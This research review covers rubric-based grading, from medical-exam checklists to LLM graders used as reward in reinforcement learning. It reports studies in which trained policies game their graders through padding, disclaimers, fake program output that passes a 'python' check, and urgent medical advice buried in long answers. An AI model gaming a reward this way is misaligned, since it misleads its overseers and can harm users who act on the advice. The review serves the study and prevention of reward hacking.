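Medical schools have argued for decades about whether itemizing makes grading more accurate. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), examiners watch candidates perform a series of set tasks. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* describes a checklist as a list of the actions that a panel of experts considers essential, and a global rating as an overall judgment of skill, for example from novice to expert.

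Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global ratings in an examination of 53 surgical residents with one to six years of training. The residents performed simulated operations at eight stations, and two surgeons marked each station. One surgeon filled in a checklist for the task and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

Reliability across the stations, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for global ratings made after a checklist, and 0.85 for global ratings alone. Checklist scores accounted for 58.4% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71.1%. The researchers found a very similar pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of how the operations had turned out. They concluded that filling in a checklist first had not made the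 surgeons' global ratings more reliable or valid.

That last finding is directly relevant to implicit aggregation, because the expert surgeons gained nothing from having the list before they gave an overall score. But in the tests by Gunjal and colleagues, the smallest AI graders gained the most. A list is more useful to a grader who doesn't already know what to look for.

Only some later medical studies favor global ratings. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports that the checklist used on an emergency-care course had poor reliability and correlated at only 0.19 with the global rating. A separate knowledge test correlated with the global rating but not significantly with the checklist. But *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* found agreement between examiners above 0.9 with either method in simulated emergencies with children.

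Checklists do best when the procedure is fixed. In *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing*, examiners used a 22-item checklist to grade how people washed and put on gowns and gloves before surgery, and their agreement was 0.99. The checklist also separated novices from more experienced staff. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, 45 physicians took ultrasound images of the same healthy person's heart. A checklist and an overall rating both distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable, perhaps because it scored each item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no. Emergency care leaves more room for different approaches, and an experienced doctor may skip a listed step without doing the job worse.

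### When itemizing helps

Nagl describes a study by Cope and colleagues in which GPT-5 graded 205 scripts from four American law-school finals. With an open prompt, its grades correlated with the professors' at between 0.66 and 0.80. With a version of the professor's own rubric, the correlation rose to between 0.78 and 0.93. Scoring each element separately didn't improve it further, and neither did comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric in view. The improvement seems to have come from the professor's knowledge of what a good answer should contain, rather than from marking each item.

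*GradeLegal*, another study in Nagl's review, found something similar in German exams. The examiners' grading scheme raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders more than a sample solution did. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, and the study had only 87 scripts.

A grader can have the criteria and still grade inaccurately. In a Polish examination for a public-procurement appeals board, an AI grader with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examining committee gave them between 8 and 37 because each contained an error serious enough to fail it.

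On this evidence, itemizing helps when the list gives the grader information it lacks or points to a fault that is easy to miss in a polished answer, and when the items distinguish the responses being graded. It helps much less when the grader is an expert, and it can make grading worse when a model writes the list from the question alone. A doctor who read the two antibiotics answers would probably notice the dose for the leftover pills without prompting, but a small model might miss it, and then the checklist item about the dose could determine whether it picks the right answer.

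## What happens when a model is trained hard against a rubric

A grader that picks the better of two answers about antibiotics might still be a poor source of reward. Nobody wrote those two answers to get a high score from it, but a policy in training writes hundreds of thousands of answers and learns from every score, including the mistaken ones. Accuracy on fixed responses is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a grader will be during training.

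Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments at Scale AI to separate two ways a policy can earn reward it doesn't deserve. The grader can make a marking error, passing a criterion that the response doesn't meet. Or the rubric can be incomplete, so that a response meets the criteria but is bad in a way none of them covers. A better grader makes fewer marking errors, but it can't penalize faults that the rubric omits.

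### One policy, two graders

The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times with GRPO, twice on 12,519 medical prompts and twice on 19,806 science prompts. The two runs in each subject differed only in the grader, which was either OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the model's responses every 25 steps, but the researchers didn't use its grades in training. On responses from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical marks and 75.8% of science marks, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

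In medicine, training against the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, raised the panel's score for the policy from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, but the score then fell to 36.0% by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising almost to the end. With the strong grader, the panel's score and the grader's score rose together.

The researchers defined an exploitation rate to measure how much of the new credit was undeserved. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader passes it now but failed it 25 steps earlier. The credit counts as incorrect if all three panel models grade the criterion as failed.

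exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel fails / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose a user asks about a sprained ankle, and the marks at two successive checks look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Grader at step 100 | Grader at step 125 | Panel models that pass it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest and ice | 4 | fail | pass | 3 of 3 |
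| Gives two signs of a fracture | 3 | fail | pass | 0 of 3 |
| Explains why to raise the ankle | 2 | fail | pass | 1 of 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | pass | pass | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 9. The only one that every panel model fails is the fracture signs criterion, which has a weight of 3, so the rate is 3/9, or 33%. Raising the ankle doesn't count as incorrect because one panel model passed it. The doctor criterion isn't included because the grader was already passing it at step 100.

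On 300 test prompts per subject, the exploitation rate under the weak grader rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

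The starting rate of 39% is a share of only the marks that had just changed from fail to pass. Those probably include many borderline cases, which would explain why the rate is so much higher than the 10.3% of medical criteria that the grader had wrongly passed, which is a share of all marks.

The rate can also rise without the policy collecting more undeserved credit. Suppose the policy gains 61 points of deserved credit and 39 of undeserved credit in the first interval. If its deserved gains later fall to 21 points because the easy improvements have run out, while its undeserved gains stay at 39, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since improvement also eventually slowed under the strong grader and the rate did not climb.

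Scores on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, point the same way:

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak grader | HealthBench score, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

After step 200, the policy with the weak grader lost about a fifth of what it had gained. (The paper puts the loss at 25%, but its own scores give 19%.)

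### How the graders went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. They used GPT-5.4 to explain each grader error in one sentence and a smaller model to sort the explanations.

In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. For example, an answer that names one symptom might pass "Names at least two symptoms that call for a doctor". In 34.6%, the grader treated something the response implied as if it were stated, as a lenient grader might with "if things get worse". In the remaining 29.4%, the grader matched the response to the criterion too loosely. For example, it might pass an answer that only discusses the overuse of antibiotics when the criterion requires saying that antibiotics do not work on colds.

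GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions with both graders, and those proportions barely changed during training. So the policy does not seem to have learned to exploit one particular weakness, as policies did when Wang and colleagues planted a bias in the grader. The researchers suggest that the errors reflect basic limits of grading by rubric. They may be right, but the same two models described and sorted every case, and those models' tendencies could have made the proportions look more alike than they were.

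This analysis treats the panel as the better grader, but the evidence for that is mixed. The researchers compared each grader with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks per subject, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training grader scored within that range, at 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so some of the 15–28% of "incorrect" credits under that grader may be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, about 4 to 6 points below the strong grader, on responses from models that had not been trained against it. The large difference between the outcomes of the two medical runs would have been hard to predict from that gap alone.

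A panel of strong models can also be fooled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that graders' agreement with a stronger reference grader on fixed responses did not reflect their effect in training. Some policies learned to write answers that fooled the reference grader as well.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task with an exact check, so the true score didn't depend on any model's opinion. Training against the exact check raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.871. Training against one degraded version of the check ended with a reported score of 0.940, but the true score had fallen to 0.667. Another kind of gap in the checker did no harm.

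The Scale AI team also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers when given only the question. This difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the policy's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it. In each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score had a magnitude between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the score's peak. Stopping training when the gap was smallest would have avoided most of the late decline in the panel's score.

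In the same test, the panel gave the model 75% on medical prompts before any training when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, it never scored above 38% in the weak run, even after training. So the model could already meet most of the criteria when told what they were. Presumably, much of what it had to learn in training was to guess what a rubric would ask for, and one way to guess well is to include a bit of everything.

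### When the rubric leaves something out

To study omissions, the researchers compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model on 500 prompts. Three panel models judged each pair of responses both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Taking majority votes and excluding ties left 432 prompts. On 304 of those, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

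The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including content. The researchers had a model classify 12,956 criteria, and those that rewarded the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. About half of the total weight was for stating a specific fact. Criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and criteria that required the grader to verify that the response was correct carried only 3.6%. None of the criteria had a negative weight.

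As one would expect from such a list, training raised the share of presence criteria the policy met, by weight, from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the criteria against faults slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The antibiotics rubric shows how this can happen even when the grader marks every criterion correctly. It penalizes the dose, but if the thorough answer had also recommended a useless supplement, no criterion would have lowered its score. People can usually list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer can mislead.

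The judges who worked without the rubric still had written instructions, which listed five qualities, warned against padding, and required them to rank a long list with several errors below a short answer with none. The long list and short answer closely resemble the trained and untrained responses. The judges were in effect applying a different rubric, and more lenient instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

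The fall in factual correctness also partly reflects length, because the scale counted false claims rather than their share. Responses that met more of the presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). The policy doesn't seem to have become less accurate per claim, but for a patient who acts on the advice, a larger number of false claims may be just as bad.

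The same policy did less badly on HealthBench prompts, where its overall rating without the rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The paper links the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which criteria against faults carry 22.5% of the weight. But the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges did not see them, so their balance can't explain the smaller fall. Shorter answers might explain it, since responses on those prompts grew only to 3,444 characters.

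The evidence linking the imbalance in the rubrics to the damage is correlational, and nobody has yet shown that one caused the other. The researchers leave the obvious experiments, such as changing the weights or adding criteria for specific faults, to future work. They also trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

The four runs give a rough estimate of how much grading errors and omissions from the rubric each contribute. Overall ratings made without the rubric fell in every run, even with the strong grader. In medicine they fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. If the strong grader made no errors, omissions would account for about 40% of the decline under the weak grader in medicine and 20% in science. The strong grader does make some errors, so the true shares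 may be lower. Grading errors therefore probably mattered more than omissions in these runs.

Software tests also have omissions, as Zhao and colleagues found with their coding agents, so a rubric's omissions are no reason to count it as judgment. Marking errors are more relevant to whether rubrics count as judgment, because whether a response has "explained" something is often a matter of opinion.

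### The case that a cheap grader is good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, published four months later, seems to contradict the first half of these findings. For the paper, researchers at ETH Zurich and the data company Handshake AI screened 52 AI models as graders and chose 12 to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The prompts and expert rubrics came from HealthBench and from the law and finance parts of PRBench. The researchers used three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as references to measure each grader's accuracy on fixed responses and later to score the trained policies.

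These are some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench's hard prompts. F1 measures agreement with the references.

| Training grader | F1 on fixed responses | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 31% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 32% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 29% |
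| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 21% |
| No training | | 16% |

Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, came within 1.0 point of the best available grader on average across the three subjects. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference grader. GPT-OSS-20B was even cheaper but was 2.7 points behind the best grader on average. On the mixed set of hard and ordinary HealthBench prompts, it was 6.2 points behind, and the policy trained with it improved less than half as much as the one trained with the best grader.

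The title overstates the results. The researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the policies' results, and they write that their averages do not mean graders are interchangeable. In their table, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1, but the policy's score doubled when it was trained with Gemma 4 26B and halved when it was trained with Qwen3 8B. The researchers don't know why training with Qwen3 8B failed. With LFM2 24B as the grader, the smallest policy's average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

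### Why the two studies mostly agree

A cheap grader can still be a strong one. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 90.4% of medical marks, a rate much closer to their strong grader's than to GPT-4o-mini's. The later study did not include GPT-4o-mini among its 12 graders.

The two studies also gave their policies very different amounts of training in which to exploit weaknesses in their graders. Each HealthBench run in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* lasted about 100 steps and produced about 96,000 graded responses. Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes through 12,519 medical prompts with 16 responses per prompt, or about a million responses. Their weak and strong runs were only about 1 point apart on HealthBench at step 100, and had they stopped there, they might well have concluded that GPT-4o-mini was good enough. By step 450 the gap was almost 4 points. Steps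 in the two studies are not equivalent, since the batches and settings differed, but given the difference in training length, the results don't clearly conflict.

The studies can't conflict about what the rubrics leave out, because only one of them checked for it. In the cheap-grader study, policies trained on HealthBench and PRBench rubrics, and reference graders then scored them on new prompts with rubrics from the same collections. A policy that had learned to pad its answers with whatever such rubrics tend to reward would have scored well in both training and evaluation. The researchers say they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. With every grader they used, responses in law and finance grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. Some of the added text may have been useful, and judges without a rubric could have helped to determine whether it was.

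It is still unclear how well a grader's accuracy on fixed responses predicts the policy it will produce. Mahmoud and colleagues compared only two training graders, too few to establish a general relationship. Across the 12 graders in the later study, accuracy explained part of the difference between policies but left much of it unexplained.

### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

The kind of grading error probably explains some of the rest. Suppose a grader passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, at random. Wrong answers then earn 0.2 on average and right answers 0.9, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Because right answers still earn more, GRPO still pushes the policy in the right direction, but more slowly. More generally, with a false-pass rate a and a false-fail rate b, the difference is 1 − a − b.

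The formula fails if the policy can influence when the errors happen. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a deliberately damaged version of a perfect check. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Then they made the check pass any answer that contained the word "python". At the start this caused very few errors, because the policy rarely wrote that word. But the policy learned to write what looked like a program followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

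With the word "Certainly" instead, accuracy levelled off too low but did not collapse, since a policy can open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly. So two graders with the same accuracy on fixed responses can have opposite effects, depending on whether the behavior that fools them gets in the way of a good answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, similarly concludes that for graders and automatic checks in general, whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The Scale AI and cheap-grader studies used only Qwen policies, so their numbers may not carry over to other models.

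### Dropping criteria at random

A policy may exploit a rubric because it faces the same criteria at every step, so changing them might help. *Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, tested this in August 2026. At each training step, it leaves a random share of a prompt's criteria out of the reward but always keeps at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same subset so that GRPO compares scores based on the same criteria.

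With all four criteria of the antibiotics rubric, the thorough answer beats the cautious one by 8 points to 7, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +1 every time. If dropout removes one criterion at random, the thorough answer still wins in three cases out of four, but without the item on symptoms it loses by 5 points to 7. Its average advantage therefore falls from +1 to +0.5. An answer that was ahead on several criteria would have kept its full advantage. Dropout thus weakens the reward for responses whose lead depends on one item, as is often the case with shortcuts.

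The researchers trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them on HealthBench's hard prompts and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for it rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. These are the stronger grader's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

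| Test and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ResearchQA, 4B | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

In the 8B medical run, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

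The medical gains are uncertain because results vary between runs. The researchers ran one setting twice, the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1%, which is no better than training without dropout. That 3-point difference is as large as any of the medical gains. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance.

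A refinement called block dropout removes similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same habit. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two 4B medical runs, and block dropout scored lower than the stronger one.

The researchers also tried Tyagi and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which current responses differ. It did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, averaging 27.0% against 28.2%. The researchers suspect that it concentrates training on the items the policy is learning to exploit. They had to simplify the method for their data, so this is not a full test of it.

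Dropout slowed the decline more than it raised the best score. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy without dropout peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average of the best dropout run. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a stronger grader would get a higher score by stopping near the peak than by training longer with dropout. If the developer can't tell when to stop, dropout limits how far the score falls.

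Scoring with a random subset of the rubric's items does not protect against omissions, because the subset contains nothing that the full rubric left out. It can even create temporary omissions, since the item about the leftover pills will sometimes be excluded.

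## How adding up criteria changes what is rewarded

Even with a sound list of criteria and a grader that never makes a mistake, someone has to choose how to combine the marks into a reward. This is true even when the marks are physical measurements. In one manufacturing task in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, a program measures how closely a simulated part matches a reference model. The score is 0.70 times the share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the reference, plus 0.30 times the share within 2.0 mm. Suppose one part has 60% of its surface within 0.3 mm and 90% within 2.0 mm, while another has 72% within both limits. The second part scores higher, 0.72 to 0.69, but with equal weights the first would score higher, 0.75 to 0.72. The right weights depend on what the part is for, so measuring the parts again won't reveal them.

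### How easy points replace an important one

A weighted sum lets points for one criterion make up for points lost on another, which researchers call compensation. Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever" without giving the baby's age. A short answer covers only how urgent the problem is, while a long answer includes advice on home care but never says when a baby needs a doctor urgently. The long answer's points for home care can make up for the points it loses for that omission.

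| Criterion | Weight | Group | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | 3 | Urgency | met | not met |
| Says what temperature counts as a fever | 3 | Urgency | met | met |
| Recommends extra feeds | 2 | Home care | not met | met |
| Recommends light clothing | 2 | Home care | not met | met |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.6 | 0.7 |
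| Score if a group counts only when complete | | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The long answer gets the higher weighted sum because its home-care advice earns more points than the missing warning loses. If a group of criteria earns points only when all of them are met, the short answer scores higher.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect of compensation in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts, using a weighted sum as the reward and a model from ByteDance's Doubao family as the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the policy on two measures. "Rubric coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. "Appropriateness" is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, which doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These measure whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating an emergency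 referral clearly.

Over three runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller policy's average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. It answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that prompt. One was that the referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care. Judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, as Mahmoud and colleagues had found in their own experiments.

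The researchers also tested whether the reward itself created this incentive. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore gain by dropping the most important advice and mentioning one more item.

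### Requiring criteria to hold together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. If Wₖ is the total weight of group k, and gₖ is 1 when the response meets every criterion in that group and 0 otherwise, then

grouped reward = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + W_K g_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

This changes what the policy gains by improving on one criterion. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy meets criterion i, and assume that it meets each criterion independently of the others. In a weighted sum, the expected reward rises with pᵢ at a fixed rate, the criterion's weight divided by the total weight W. In the grouped reward, the rate is

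∂E[reward] / ∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / W) × (product of pⱼ for every other criterion j in group k)

So meeting a criterion adds much to the expected reward only when the policy is likely to meet the rest of its group. If the policy gives the fever temperature 90% of the time, including the urgent-care warning adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, compared with 0.3 in the weighted sum. If it recommends light clothing only 20% of the time, including the advice on feeds adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, compared with 0.2 in the weighted sum.

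The formula doesn't give a criterion more reward just because it is important. If the policy stated the fever temperature only 10% of the time, the urgent-care warning would add just 0.06 to the reward. The result also depends on how the criteria are grouped. If the temperature item were in the home-care group, the short answer would score 0.3 and the long one 0.7.

ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause. For example, an answer fails if it delays urgent care. In practice, the grader reads one paragraph describing the group and its failure clause, then gives a single verdict, rather than marking each item and multiplying the results.

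### What the controls rule out

The researchers repeated the training with many other rewards. These are the main results for the 4-billion-parameter policy:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
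| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Original criteria, marked in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with only one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Length doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness, since answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either. A strong KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from the untrained model, preserved most of the appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the policy from learning, as coverage rose by less than 2 points.

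The control for the grader is weaker because the researchers changed only the grader that tested the policies and kept the same Doubao grader for training. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different model family, ranked the policies in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But when a related Doubao model did the testing, appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1. The share of the doctors' criteria that this model marked as met and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet rose from about 28% before training to about 45% after. The policy may therefore have learned to exploit Doubao's marking errors as well as the weighted sum. Training with a different grader would help separate these two effects.

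The paper concludes that changing the aggregation alone affects how far appropriateness falls. But grouping also changes the marking, because the grader gives one verdict on several criteria together. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the marks fixed and changed only how they were weighted and combined, which brought no consistent improvement in evaluation. The rule for combining marks may matter more in training, where a policy can search for easy points, or the gains from grouping may come partly from the different marking. These two experiments don't show which explanation is right. A training run that marked each criterion separately, then multiplied the marks within each group, would better distinguish them.

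### Scoring the whole list at once

Marking each criterion separately gave the least appropriate policy, which is a problem for the idea that splitting a judgment into small checks ties the reward more closely to facts. Implicit aggregation, which gives one overall score for the same list, recovered about 38% of the loss, compared with 32% for marking the original criteria in groups.

The 1.8-point gap between those two methods is within the variation between runs, and GPT-5.6-luna scored grouping slightly higher. With the larger policy, the overall score did clearly better, reaching 47.6 compared with about 40.9 for grouping the original criteria, 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum.

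Each small mark may still be more reliable than an overall rating. But the policy learns from the total, which can be a poor guide to whether the answer serves the user even when every mark is accurate. A grader who reads the whole list can notice that the urgent advice is buried under thousands of characters, even if no item mentions it. This room for judgment also seemed to help in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. That result doesn't ground the overall score in checked outcomes, because the test also relied on an AI model applying doctors' opinions.

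Another result suggests that missing criteria matter as much as adding criteria up. The researchers added one item to every checklist to test whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the user. With this item, the weighted sum reached 34.2 on appropriateness, almost the same as grouping the original criteria. The item carried between a fifth and a half as much weight as all the original criteria together. The researchers leave it out of ProRubric because it is nearly the same as what the doctors' criteria test. But the result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation for a similar reversal, that their rubrics left out important faults. The item also resembles the broad requirement that Viswanathan and colleagues had to add to their checklists.

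### Where the remedy falls short

ProRubric's appropriateness score of 36.8 is still 17 points below the untrained model's. The paper attributes this gap to the policy's ability to make up for failing one group of criteria by passing another. But the single-group version, where that is impossible, scored 36.9, which casts doubt on the explanation. Giving partial credit within groups scored 36.3, about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so requiring every criterion to hold doesn't seem to be essential.

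Training a model to imitate the best of six responses, as scored by the rubric, avoided the fall altogether. The resulting policy reached 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same HealthBench coverage as ProRubric. So using a rubric to select responses need not cause the damage that comes from training hard to maximize the rubric score. However, the policy lost more than 5 points on each of two multiple-choice tests, one in medicine and one in science.

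The effect of training with a weighted sum also differed by domain. The researchers tested policies on 200 prompts per domain, using four general criteria for appropriateness. The weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. In dialogue, training with the overall score instead recovered most of the loss. In science, neither grouping the original criteria nor scoring them as a whole recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

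The researchers suggest that medical rubrics give credit for just naming things, whereas science rubrics often require a derivation. When they added a named item to science answers, the reward didn't change in 195 of 300 cases. But the science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and the others 27 to 32, so the effect of the subject can't be separated from that of the rubric style. It's also unclear whether the science answers got worse overall. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model's.

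### Gates, discounts and weights

Other researchers limit compensation by making some criteria depend on others. Yu and colleagues, who trained models on questions about images, set the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Additional criteria can then raise the score only if the response passes this check.

A strict gate is risky with an unreliable grader, because one wrong mark can erase a good answer's credit. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a discount instead. Suppose a criterion about using evidence makes sense only if the facts are right. Let p be the grader's probability that the response uses evidence well, q the probability that its facts are right, and λ the share of credit that remains if they are wrong. The criterion then counts as

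p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

With p = 0.9, q = 0.2 and λ = 0.2, the discount counts it as about 0.32, a weighted sum as 0.9, and a strict gate as 0. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the discount led to a score of 62.9 on a HealthBench test. The weighted sum, which doesn't protect against undeserved credit, led to 56.7, and the strict gate, which protects most, led to 54.6. These scores also come from rubrics, so they don't show whether the answers became more appropriate.

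Even a plain sum with equal weights may not give criteria equal influence. Suppose a grader's score averages 0.9 when a response meets a clear criterion and 0.1 when it doesn't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for a vague one. Meeting the clear criterion then adds four times as much to the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting this imbalance with the true labels made rankings worse, partly because it magnified the grader's random errors on vague criteria. Using a benchmark's own importance weights lowered ranking accuracy in 4 of 10 settings and raised it in 4. However, the ranking treated as correct only counts how many criteria each response meets, which put importance weights at a disadvantage.

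### A proof that some true reward always escapes

In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit on adding up criteria. For any fixed, finite set of criteria applied to every prompt, there is some possible "true reward" that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of those criteria. No such sum can predict that reward better than guessing its average each time.

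The proof treats each criterion as a direction in the space of all possible reward functions, so a list of n criteria covers at most n dimensions. With enough different prompts and responses, the space has more than n dimensions, and there is always a reward function at right angles to every criterion on the list.

Suppose two medicines each cure an illness but are dangerous together, and a rubric has one criterion for recommending each medicine. A good answer recommends exactly one. If answers recommending neither, only the first, only the second, and both are equally common, then half of the good answers and half of the bad ones meet each criterion, so no choice of weights can tell good from bad. A rule that gives credit for exactly one medicine would do so perfectly using the same two marks, so the problem is adding them.

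The theorem implies very little about rubrics written separately for each prompt, because it assumes one fixed list for all prompts. The same argument would apply to the responses to a single prompt, but it would again show only that there is some conceivable reward the rubric can't capture, and it gives no reason to think people care about that reward. The theorem also applies to a list with one item, such as a matched answer or a passed test, so it doesn't distinguish rubric rewards from outcome rewards.

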